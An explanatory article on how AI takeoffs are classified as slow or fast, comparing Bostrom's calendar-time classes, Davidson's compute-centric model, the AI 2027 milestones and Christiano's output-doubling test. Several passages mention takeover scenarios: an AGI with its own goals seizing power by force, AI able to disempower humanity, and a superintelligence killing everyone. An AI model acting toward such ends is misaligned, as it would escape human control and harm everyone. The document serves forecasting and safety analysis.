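# Criteria for classifying AI takeoff scenarios as slow or fast

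## What an AI takeoff is and why its speed is classified

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Writers classify possible takeoffs as slow or fast, or in older terms soft or hard, but they define these words differently. Some measure calendar time and others measure how quickly the world economy grows, so the same scenario can be slow by the first measure and fast by the second.

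### Takeoff speed and timelines

AI "timelines" are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, while takeoff speed describes how quickly AI advances afterwards. If AGI arrives in 2070 and superintelligence follows three weeks later, the timeline is long but the takeoff is fast, at least in calendar time. If AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence only in 2060, the timeline is short and the takeoff is slow. Timelines and takeoff speed are easy to confuse in conversation, but a forecast that AGI is fifty years away doesn't imply either a fast or a slow takeoff.

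In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, sorted scenarios into a two-by-two table by whether AGI arrives soon or much later and whether the takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Altman's reason is that a long wait, though it provides extra time, could make a slow takeoff less likely. The world would keep building computers during the wait, so the first AGI would have more computing power to run on (a "compute overhang", or hardware overhang), which could make the takeoff faster. He also expected shorter timelines to make coordination easier. Both points are guesses, and the table can be used without accepting them.

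### The intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

The classic argument for expecting a takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes this conclusion, including the condition, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*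 (Vinge, 1993). Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument about what happens next doesn't depend on when the machine is built. The argument is weaker on speed, because it gives a reason to expect each generation of machines to produce a better one but no reason to expect this to take an afternoon rather than a decade.

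Good's explosion depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a system designed to understand and improve itself a "seed AI". But the process doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. A company whose current model does much of the research on its next model has the same kind of loop, with people still in it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. This is decent evidence that such a loop has started, but we can infer little about its strength because the figure is OpenAI's own and three times the output need not mean three times the progress.

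Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the work gets harder. In 2008 Andreas Ehn, commenting on Brad Templeton's blog post *Better word than "singularity"*, worked out an extreme case. Ehn assumed that computers double in speed every two years while people design them, and that machine minds as capable as people then take over the design, running on each new generation of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. If this continues, the intervals add up to four years, at which point speed is in theory infinite.

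Ehn noted that this assumes away physical limits. It also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. Suppose instead that each doubling needs *d* times as much thought as the one before. The designers' speed has doubled in the meantime, so each interval is *d*/2 times as long as the last:

| Growth in difficulty per doubling (*d*) | Successive intervals, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
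| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Every doubling falls within 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Every doubling falls within 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Progress slows down |

All four rows are cases of recursive self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about how fast a mind grows by reinvesting its cognitive gains.

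### Where the labels came from

Discussion of AI takeoff developed around the "technological singularity", Vinge's name for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the old ways of predicting the future useless. The older labels, "hard" and "soft" takeoff, were both in use by 16 September 1998, when Vinge sent the Extropians email list a short classification of possible futures: no singularity, a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. He did not give a duration for either kind of takeoff. He thought the most likely future was a very hard takeoff through "fine-grained" distributed systems, roughly meaning large numbers of small networked devices, so his use of "hard" did not imply that one machine or company would get far ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's own claims, but gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how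 fast the changes would come and was not willing to elaborate on them or defend them.

Later definitions gave takeoffs specific durations, but these differed. Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* as one that takes days or hours. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge said a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and a soft one would take years. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, use "hard" for takeoffs that last anywhere from minutes to months and "soft" for those that last years or decades.

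Templeton proposed replacing the term "the singularity" with "the Takeoff", because students of the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs. Around the same time, Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing over whether a single project could outstrip the rest of the world. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then sorted takeoffs by calendar time into slow, moderate and fast. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later defined "slow" with a test based on the growth of world output.

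Now that so many people use the term, "slow" can mislead. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the "slow" future may arrive sooner. In a sharp ("fast") takeoff, people don't seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. In a smooth ("slow") one, they start early, and the acceleration starts early too. A policymaker who hears "slow takeoff" could easily conclude that there is no hurry, which is close to the opposite of what the speaker meant. The essay recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, with "soft" and "hard" as an acceptable second choice because they have somewhat more history.

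### What people want from the label

People classify takeoffs by speed mostly to know how much time there will be between the first clear signs of a takeoff and the point when nobody can correct a mistake. In 2005, Vinge expected a hard takeoff to give no more warning than an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning. He could be hopeful about a soft takeoff.

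Others care more about what people could do with the time a slow takeoff allows. Altman argued that a slow takeoff gives people longer to work out by experiment how to make the systems safe, and lets policymakers understand what is happening and put regulation in place. The French AI safety centre CeSIA likewise argues in its teaching material that developers can fix flaws they find in their safety methods before AI becomes significantly more powerful, and that institutions have time to coordinate.

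Labeling a takeoff slow or fast gives only a rough idea of whether there is time to respond, because engineering, legislation and treaty-making take different amounts of time. Eight months is a long time for engineers who can rerun their tests every night, but it is short for a legislature and probably far too short to negotiate a treaty.

### The routes to superintelligence

Vinge's 1993 list of ways to reach superhuman intelligence included computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology. Arguments about takeoff speed mostly concern four routes.

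- Large language models and other de novo AI. De novo AGI is AGI that engineers design from the ground up, without copying the brain. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the leading candidate: developers train a very large network to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.
- Neuromorphic and brain-inspired AI. Here engineers borrow key principles of the brain without copying any particular brain. Good expected something in this direction, since he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". Neuromorphic hardware is a separate matter: the chips follow brain-like principles, but the software on them need not.
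- Whole brain emulation. Researchers would scan a particular brain and make a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Vinge, who called it uploading, liked the fact that it sidesteps most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible.
- Biological enhancement. This route raises human intelligence itself, for instance by embryo selection, genetic engineering or drugs. The product is a cleverer person and not an AI, so it counts as a takeoff only by extension: either the enhanced people become superintelligent, or they build the AI that does.

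### The steps of a classification

Suppose AGI arrives in January 2031 and superintelligence that September. Three companies reach it within a few weeks of one another, and capability climbs steeply but without a sudden jump.

1. Choose the milestones and the measure. The milestones are less firm than they look. Yudkowsky's glossary calls human-equivalence "ambiguous and arguable", and his hard takeoff may begin below it. At the far end, the LessWrong definition asks for an AI capable enough to control the fate of civilization. Vinge in 1993 separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality; he doubted that a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. A clock that stops at the weak kind will usually give a shorter takeoff than one that waits for the strong kind. The measure is open to dispute as well.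 In the 1998 discussion Hal Finney doubted that economic growth was the right one, because new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could take them up, and Hanson answered that this had been true of growth for a long time. For the example, take AGI and superintelligence as the milestones and calendar time as the measure. The result is eight months.

2. Apply the threshold. Eight months is a hard takeoff by the LessWrong definition and far too long for Yudkowsky's. It falls into the gap between Vinge's two classes of 2005, since it is neither under 100 hours nor a matter of years. None of these thresholds is the official one, so the label means little unless the threshold travels with it.

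3. Check the shape and the number of leading projects. Contributors to LessWrong describe a hard takeoff as abrupt and local as well as quick. The example is quick, but it is not abrupt, and with three companies level it is not local. Nothing is inconsistent about that. As an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum points out (*What are the differences between a singularity*), a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast in the end. "Eight months, continuous, three projects" is a better record of the scenario than either "fast" or "hard".

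4. Ask which mechanism would produce that result. The temptation is to start here, and to reason that an AI which improves itself must take off fast. The table of doublings shows why that fails: self-improvement is present in every row, including the one in which progress slows down. For the scenario of 2031, a mechanism has to account for the eight months, perhaps through a large stock of idle computing power and research problems that get harder only gradually. It also has to account for three companies staying level while each of them has an AI that speeds up its own research. If no plausible mechanism does both, the classification still stands, but there is little reason to expect the scenario.

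## Classifying by calendar time between two milestones

One criterion classifies a takeoff as slow or fast by how much calendar time AI takes to get from one level of capability to a higher one. The best-known version of this test is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### Bostrom's three classes

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine becomes roughly as capable as a representative human adult who has the information sources and technology available in developed countries. He fixes that standard at its 2014 level, so it doesn't rise if people later become more capable. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intelligence of present-day humanity. In between, the system may reach the "civilization baseline", where it equals all of humanity combined, and the "crossover", where it becomes the main source of its own further improvement. The crossover matters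 for predicting a takeoff's speed, but the classification depends only on the time between the start and the end.

*Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, lists his three classes and their durations. The last column below summarizes what Bostrom thought people could do in each case.

| Class | Duration | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one approach after another, train new experts, build new security systems, negotiate treaties |
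| Moderate | Months or years | Apply systems that already exist, with too little time to build new ones or settle hard coordination problems |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | At most, take simple actions that someone planned in advance |

The classes also differ in how useful early preparation is. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to make most early preparations obsolete, because better solutions would appear along the way. In a fast takeoff, the outcome depends almost entirely on those preparations, and people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late. He thought a moderate takeoff could stay secret, for instance inside a covert state programme, and could give small groups unusual influence during the upheaval.

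Bostrom introduces each set of durations with "such as", so they are examples and leave gaps. A takeoff of three weeks falls between "days" and "months", and one of twelve years falls between "years" and "decades". One way to classify such cases is by the response column. In three weeks a government could use its existing powers and agencies but could hardly create new ones, which fits the moderate class. Someone else could reasonably count three weeks as 21 days and call the takeoff fast.

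A bigger practical problem is that the moderate class is so wide. It includes takeoffs of two months and nine years, though the second is more than fifty times as long and calls for very different plans. Bostrom considered a slow takeoff improbable, based on his equation relating design effort to difficulty, but readers who reject that forecast can still use his classes.

### Davidson's measure: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

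In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used an earlier interval: the time it would take for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate to rise from 20% to 100%. This interval ends at AGI, roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson chose it because he thought the larger disagreement was about the period between AI that is below human level but hugely important and AI that matches people. He also thought it very likely that AI at the 100% mark would be able to disempower humanity permanently. If so, measuring from human level leaves out most of the warning time.

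Davidson's measure counts cognitive tasks, though summaries often describe it in terms of jobs, as Scott Alexander does in his review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A cognitive task is any part of a workflow that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. This includes the part of a plumber's work that involves working out what is wrong and deciding what to do, but not turning the wrench. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. If people earned 2% of all pay that year by answering customers' questions, AI that could take over this work would add two percentage points to the total.

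AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from the necessary adjustments and could make them within a year by prioritising them. It can "automate" the task only if there is also enough computing power to run it in place of everyone who does the task. An AI that can perform half of all tasks doesn't meet the 50% mark if there is only enough computing power to run one copy. The measure concerns what AI could do, so takeoff can be rapid even in a year when few firms adopt it.

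Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He rejected 5% because a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% because AI might already be transforming the world by then. He estimated that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

His estimate comes from dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AGI than to train the 20% AI, where effective compute means computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess in the Open Philanthropy report was 10,000 times as much, with anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The speed is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows:

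1. In a simple model without any help from AI, it grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Four orders of magnitude then take 8 years.
2. A more detailed model of human investment, with additional bottlenecks, raises the answer to about 12 years.
3. Adding the effect of AI on research and on the economy cuts this to about 5 years.
4. Running the model many times, with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values, gives a median of about 3 years. Some large distances drop out because they are inconsistent with AGI being easy to train, and in some runs AI research is easier to automate than other work.

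The drop from 12 years to 5 shows how much the result depends on AI speeding up its own development. Davidson then adjusted the model's output by eye for what it leaves out, such as delays in deployment and sudden breakthroughs, and kept a median of 3 years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter account of the work, gives his rough probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

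| Tasks counted from 20% to 100% | Under 3 months | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks in the world economy | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research and development | not given | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Takeoff looks slower in the second row, although the forecaster and the imagined future are the same. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it is already doing more than 20% of AI research, and progress has sped up. The interval measured from an AI research milestone starts before this speedup, and his median for it is 5 years.

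He also expected the interval closest to Bostrom's, from AGI to superintelligence, to take less than a year. His main reason was that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, at a time when algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year. His estimate of takeoff length is therefore 5 years, 3 years or under 1 year, depending on the milestones. By Bostrom's thresholds, the first two durations are moderate, and so is the third unless it is only weeks or days.

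Davidson described his probabilities as still massively in flux, and at least one of the model's assumptions quickly became outdated. The model assumed that investors would recognize the importance of AI around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten already considered far too conservative in 2023. An earlier surge in spending brings AGI closer but doesn't necessarily shorten the takeoff, because it leaves less room for the later growth in spending that would help AI cross the gap quickly.

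In a later talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, given in September 2023 and published in June 2024, Davidson (2024) discussed the risks of a fast takeoff and called software progress a major driver of recent advances in AI. He counted better training algorithms and data as software progress, along with better ways of prompting models and equipping them with tools. This affects how long a takeoff lasts because developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first.

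### AI 2027 by the stopwatch

AI 2027, a scenario from 2025 that describes the next few years of AI in detail, is a useful test case because its authors attached dates to their milestones. They wrote two endings, one in which AI companies keep racing and one in which development slows down. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, list four milestones for the racing version:

- March 2027: a superhuman coder, which does the best human coder's work on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
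- August 2027: a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human AI researcher on the same terms.
- November 2027: a superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human at AI research.
- December 2027: artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Subtracting the first milestone's date from the second's then gives the interval used for classification. Because the dates give only the month, each interval could be up to a month longer or shorter than calculated.

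| Interval | Length | Range allowed by the dates | Bostrom's thresholds | Everyday usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superintelligence | 9 months | 8 to 10 months | Moderate | Fast |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence | 4 months | 3 to 5 months | Moderate | Fast |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 1 month | 1 day to 2 months | Moderate, unassigned or fast | Fast |

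All three are fast in everyday usage. Most people would call it fast if machines went from writing code to outperforming everyone at everything in nine months. By Bostrom's thresholds, the first two are moderate. The third could be fast or moderate, because an interval from November to December could be as short as one day or as long as two months.

The 4-month interval is probably the best match for a takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. The superhuman coder can still depend on human scientists to decide which experiments to run, so it falls below AGI. The superhuman researcher does all of one very demanding job, though the definition doesn't require competence in law or medicine. The superintelligent researcher is well past human level, so the last interval covers only the end of the takeoff.

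Kokotajlo and Lifland also set a lower end milestone than Bostrom does. They define a superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best human professional in each field is twice the best professional's lead over the median one. Bostrom compares the system with all of humanity working together, so by his standard the takeoff might well still be under way in December 2027.

The forecast behind the scenario is far less definite. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no increase in the computing power used for training, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median date for superintelligence at April 2028, a gap of 13 months. Their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100, or from 3 months to more than seventy years. By Bostrom's thresholds, the scenario is a moderate takeoff, but the forecast covers both moderate and slow ones. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that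 the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier models did. This moves the start of the interval, but calculating its length also requires the new date of superintelligence.

### Whether "human-level" has a date

AI doesn't acquire human skills all at once, so there may be no particular day when it becomes human-level. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to get good at coding up and running experiments before it gets good at choosing them, because code is easier to check and there is more of it to learn from. They saw the same pattern in the systems of 2025. Still, they give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher or very close to one, partly because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard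 for AI.

It is also unclear which human is the standard. Bostrom compares the machine with a representative adult, Davidson with a professional, and Kokotajlo and Lifland with the best person in the field.

Suppose AI overtakes professionals at programming in 2027, at most other intellectual work by 2029, and at the last remaining skill in 2034, and that superintelligence arrives in 2035. The takeoff from AGI to superintelligence lasts six years if AGI means matching people at most tasks, but one year if it means matching them at every task. The second definition makes almost any takeoff look fast, because by the time AI masters its weakest skill, it is far better than people at the others.

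Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a milder kind of AGI in mind. Their takeoff then looks long because AI still has much further to go after it reaches that milestone. Two forecasters who expect the same progress each year can therefore disagree about takeoff speed if they start counting from different milestones.

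The usual reply is to choose milestones that don't need a single date for "human-level". Davidson tracks the percentage of tasks that AI can take over, while Kokotajlo and Lifland name particular jobs. Both approaches have problems. Davidson grants in the *Takeoff speeds report* that quantities like his are mostly not straightforward to measure, at least today, and new tasks will appear that had no economic value in 2020. The 100% milestone also brings back the earlier problem that one last skill AI is slow to master could delay it for years after AI has transformed everything else. Tobias Baumann proposes following AI's share of the economy instead.

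The objection refutes the idea that a takeoff has one true start. It is a much weaker argument against using calendar time, because time can be measured between any two events that people can recognise. But it would be sensible to try both a stricter and a looser starting point to see whether the class changes. In the example above, it doesn't change under Bostrom's scheme, because one year and six years are both moderate.

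### Calendar time and the work that fits into it

Others accept the milestones but object to using calendar time as the measure. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post based on discussions at a 2019 summer programme on AI safety, argues that the important measure is how much work people can do on AI alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) before superintelligence arrives. Its main example is a human-level AI made up of simulated people who remain loyal to humanity. Such an AI would in effect make humanity think faster, so people might stay in full control of a takeoff that lasts only a few days. A less exotic example is automation that makes every computer scientist 100 times as effective.

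With that multiplier, the 4 months from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in AI 2027 would be equivalent to 400 months of effort at today's pace, or about 33 years. By this measure, a short takeoff with the multiplier could allow more safety work than a much longer one without it.

This arithmetic overstates the benefit of faster research, though. Researchers who write code 100 times faster still have to wait for experiments to finish. Whatever speeds up safety research may speed up the rest of AI research just as much, in which case the systems that safety researchers study would change faster too.

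The post describes its sample measures, such as counting the safety papers published between the two milestones, as only anecdotal. A commenter replied that the idea would be hard to turn into a working measure. People's output can change enormously in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War, so the commenter argued that nobody can predict how much work will get done in a given period, or knows how much work alignment requires. The commenter concluded that people should want more clock time.

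Calendar time is also the right unit for anything that AI can't easily speed up. Better programming tools don't make an election campaign or a court case 100 times shorter. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world will have to deal with some challenges much faster than human institutions are designed for, without time for lengthy deliberation or trial and error. For a research team, though, the amount of useful work is probably a better measure, if someone can estimate it.

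### Capability and its effects

The classification can also depend on whether the milestones measure AI's capabilities or its effects on the world. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses "capabilities takeoff" for how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence, and "impact takeoff" for how quickly its effects go from significant to transformative, on the scale of the industrial revolution. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

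Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in one year, but safety rules keep it out of most of the economy and governments lift them gradually over forty years. The capabilities takeoff takes a year and the impact takeoff takes decades. The impact takeoff can also be the shorter of the two, if firms adopt advanced AI with less delay than they adopted earlier versions. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until an AGI with its own goals suddenly takes power by force.

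The timing of effects also differs by field. AI might change software within months while construction companies wait for machinery and permits, and a military might adopt it on its own schedule. Davidson thought impact was probably more important than capability but harder to forecast, since more things influence it, so he concentrated on capability, which seems reasonable for a forecast. A classification can give durations for both, and people preparing for dangerous capabilities should pay more attention to the capability duration, because the visible effects may come too late to serve as a warning.

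### Years of progress per calendar year

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring a rate instead of an interval. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology over the last 20 years or so, in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, they will make in each calendar year.

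Cotra uses the question to separate three views:

- On the fast view, AI that automates AI research leads within months to AI far beyond human ability. Physical technology barely speeds up while this is happening. Afterwards it takes months or less to produce technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop.
- On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but the loop gains strength only when machines automate the physical side as well, including everything that goes into making AI hardware. The acceleration is more gradual and shows up in the physical world earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
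- Many sceptics expect no takeoff. Research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down, so each calendar year still brings about one year of progress.

Measuring progress in old-pace years makes it easier to see how much a lead in AI could matter. Suppose a country has a 6-month lead. If physical technology advances 10 old-pace years per calendar year, the lead amounts to 5 years of progress at the old pace, which may matter no more than many past advantages. At 400 old-pace years per calendar year, it amounts to 200 years, and Cotra thinks a centuries-long lead in weapons technology would probably let a country impose its will on everyone else.

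The same unit works for software. Kokotajlo and Lifland use an "AI R&D progress multiplier", meaning how many weeks of progress in algorithms without the help of recent AI would equal one week with it. They also estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI assistance, on a fixed supply of hardware. Dividing the second figure by the first shows how the scenario fits so much into 2027:

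| Stage | Time for people alone | Multiplier, start to end | Time at the starting multiplier | Time at the final multiplier | Time in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 9.6 months | 1.9 months | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 9.1 months | 0.9 months | 3 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 4.6 months | 0.6 months | 1 month |

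The central estimates add up to 118 years of human work, which takes 9 months in the scenario, an average of about 157 years of software progress per calendar year. On Cotra's fast view, the rate for physical technology could stay low during the same months. People inside an AI company would then experience a fast takeoff while people outside saw little change in the machines and materials around them. Separate rates for software and physical technology show this difference, which a single label for the whole world would hide.

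A rate also avoids the need to decide exactly when AI becomes human-level or superintelligent, but it requires a baseline. That baseline is uncertain because once AI does most of the research, nobody can observe what people would have achieved without it. Estimates are already very uncertain at the top of the scale, where Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years for the time people alone would need for the last stage.

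## Classifying by growth in economic output

A takeoff can also be classified as slow or fast by how the world economy grows during it. The calendar-time tests depend on milestones in AI capability, and people disagree about where to put them, but statisticians already estimate world output, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Paul Christiano based a test on world output in "Takeoff Speeds", a February 2018 blog post.

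### Christiano's doubling test

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. Output doubles in four years at about 19% annual growth, and in one year at 100%. In an online debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano put recent growth at 3 to 4% a year, which doubles output in roughly 20 years (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

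The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost every scenario would pass the test, because any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year interval in which it at least doubles, unless the economy shrinks in the other years.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff for two reasons. A cruder version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, and he thought a cruder AGI would have almost as big an impact. He therefore expected people to have AI powerful enough for perhaps 50% growth a year some years before they have AI that doubles output annually. If he is right, AI will already have changed the world enormously by the time the most powerful systems arrive. People would need very different plans if growth instead jumped from 3% to 100%, because those systems would then arrive in a world that AI had changed little. He also considered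 growth a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage.

### The test applied to annual growth rates

The test uses the product of the growth factors for the four years before the first doubling year. If output grows by 15, 20, 25 and 40% in those years, the product is 1.15 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 1.40, or about 2.4, so output has more than doubled. The table compares this case with two others, all with invented numbers.

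| Series | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Output multiplied over years 1 to 4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 15% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 110% | 2.4 | Slow |
| Sudden jump | 3% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 110% | 1.17 | Fast |
| Late surge | 3% | 5% | 20% | 60% | 110% | 2.08 | Slow |

The late surge counts as slow, even though output grows by only 8% over its first two years and by 92% over the next two. People watching the growth figures would see obviously unusual growth for about two years, compared with four in the steady climb. The test specifies how much output must grow over the four years but not when, so a scenario classified as slow may not give four years of warning.

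In his original wording, Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, "etc.", and this second condition rules out the late surge. The figures here assume that output grew 3% a year before each series began, and they count whole calendar years. In the late surge, output first doubles within two years in years 4 and 5, but it grows only 1.5-fold over the eight years before that. In the steady climb, the corresponding growth is almost exactly 2.0-fold, so that case is borderline. Most discussions use only the four-year condition, but anyone who wants "slow" to mean a long run-up should probably apply both.

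Classifications close to the threshold also depend on how often output is measured. With monthly figures and even growth within each year, the first 12-month period in which output doubles in the late surge begins about nine weeks before year 5. Output grows only about 1.9-fold in the four years before that period, so the classification changes to fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo applied the same rule to history in a note for the research group AI Impacts. He looked for periods in which world output doubled without having already doubled over a period four times as long, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the time farming began, probably having never before doubled in as few as 24,000 years.

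By this rule, the Industrial Revolution was slow, and a fast AI takeoff would be the first such event in about 5,000 years. This is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because estimates of ancient output are very rough and economic growth has rarely changed pace.

### When output never doubles in a year

The test leaves a third possibility, usually called "no takeoff", in which world output never doubles within a year. This includes a future in which growth stays at 3%, but also one in which growth rises to 30% and stays there, so that output doubles every 2.6 years and grows 190-fold in two decades. "No takeoff" would be an odd name for the second future, and one stricter definition requires that growth never exceed about 30% in any year. Superintelligence could exist under either definition, because laws or shortages could keep it from doing most kinds of work for a long time.

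Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, roughly as the Industrial Revolution did. They identified three reasons it might. Investment can add AI workers in a way that it can't add human ones, so output could grow more than in proportion to the inputs. The AI workforce could also expand very quickly, and automating many tasks within a short period would by itself raise output sharply. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and concluded that these do not decisively rule out explosive growth.

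That conclusion is weaker than a forecast of explosive growth. Ten times today's growth is also only 30 to 40% a year, far below the 100% in Christiano's test, so someone could accept all of Erdil and Besiroglu's claims and still expect output never to double in a year.

The third outcome's classification also depends on what counts as world output. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds and converted the world to its own purposes. If output includes whatever the AI then builds, this takeoff is extremely fast. If it includes only the human economy, output never doubles, and the scenario counts as no takeoff. Yudkowsky was willing to count the AI's production, which is the only sensible way to use the test here.

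### Evidence before the verdict

Observers can rule out a fast takeoff once output has doubled over four years without doubling in any single year. They can confirm a fast takeoff only after output has doubled in a single year, and by then the information may be useless. The same asymmetry made it hard for Yudkowsky and Christiano to agree on a bet. Christiano suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom". He thought such growth very likely, but noted that Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until doom arrived. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and said 10% growth clearly caused by widespread AI would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

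While AI is still a small part of the economy, the growth of its own output is more informative than the growth of the whole economy. The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* objects that AI could progress gradually and still have no major effect on world output until just before it became transformative, because it starts from a small base. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output.

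Suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total roughly doubled over those four years. Tripling is therefore close to the boundary between slow and fast. The table extends the calculation to other growth rates, holding human output constant.

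| AI output each year multiplies by | AI output when the first doubling year begins, as a share of human output | World output multiplied over the previous four years | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Output never doubles in a year | Not applicable | No takeoff |
| 2.5 | 200% | 2.85 | Slow |
| 3 | 100% | 1.98 | On the boundary |
| 4 | 50% | 1.50 | Fast |

A little growth in human output is enough to make the tripling case count as slow. AI output grows smoothly and exponentially in all four rows, so a takeoff can count as fast without a sudden breakthrough.

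The model leaves out complementarity, in which people and AI produce more together than they would in total separately. Complementarity makes AI raise output earlier, while people still do much of the work, and so favours a slow takeoff. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of it, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would be enough to make the takeoff unambiguously slow. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a process can't go much faster than its slowest steps, so if people keep those steps, AI adds little until it replaces them completely. The commenter called this a crux, and it is partly empirical, since firms can measure what teams of people and AI produce.

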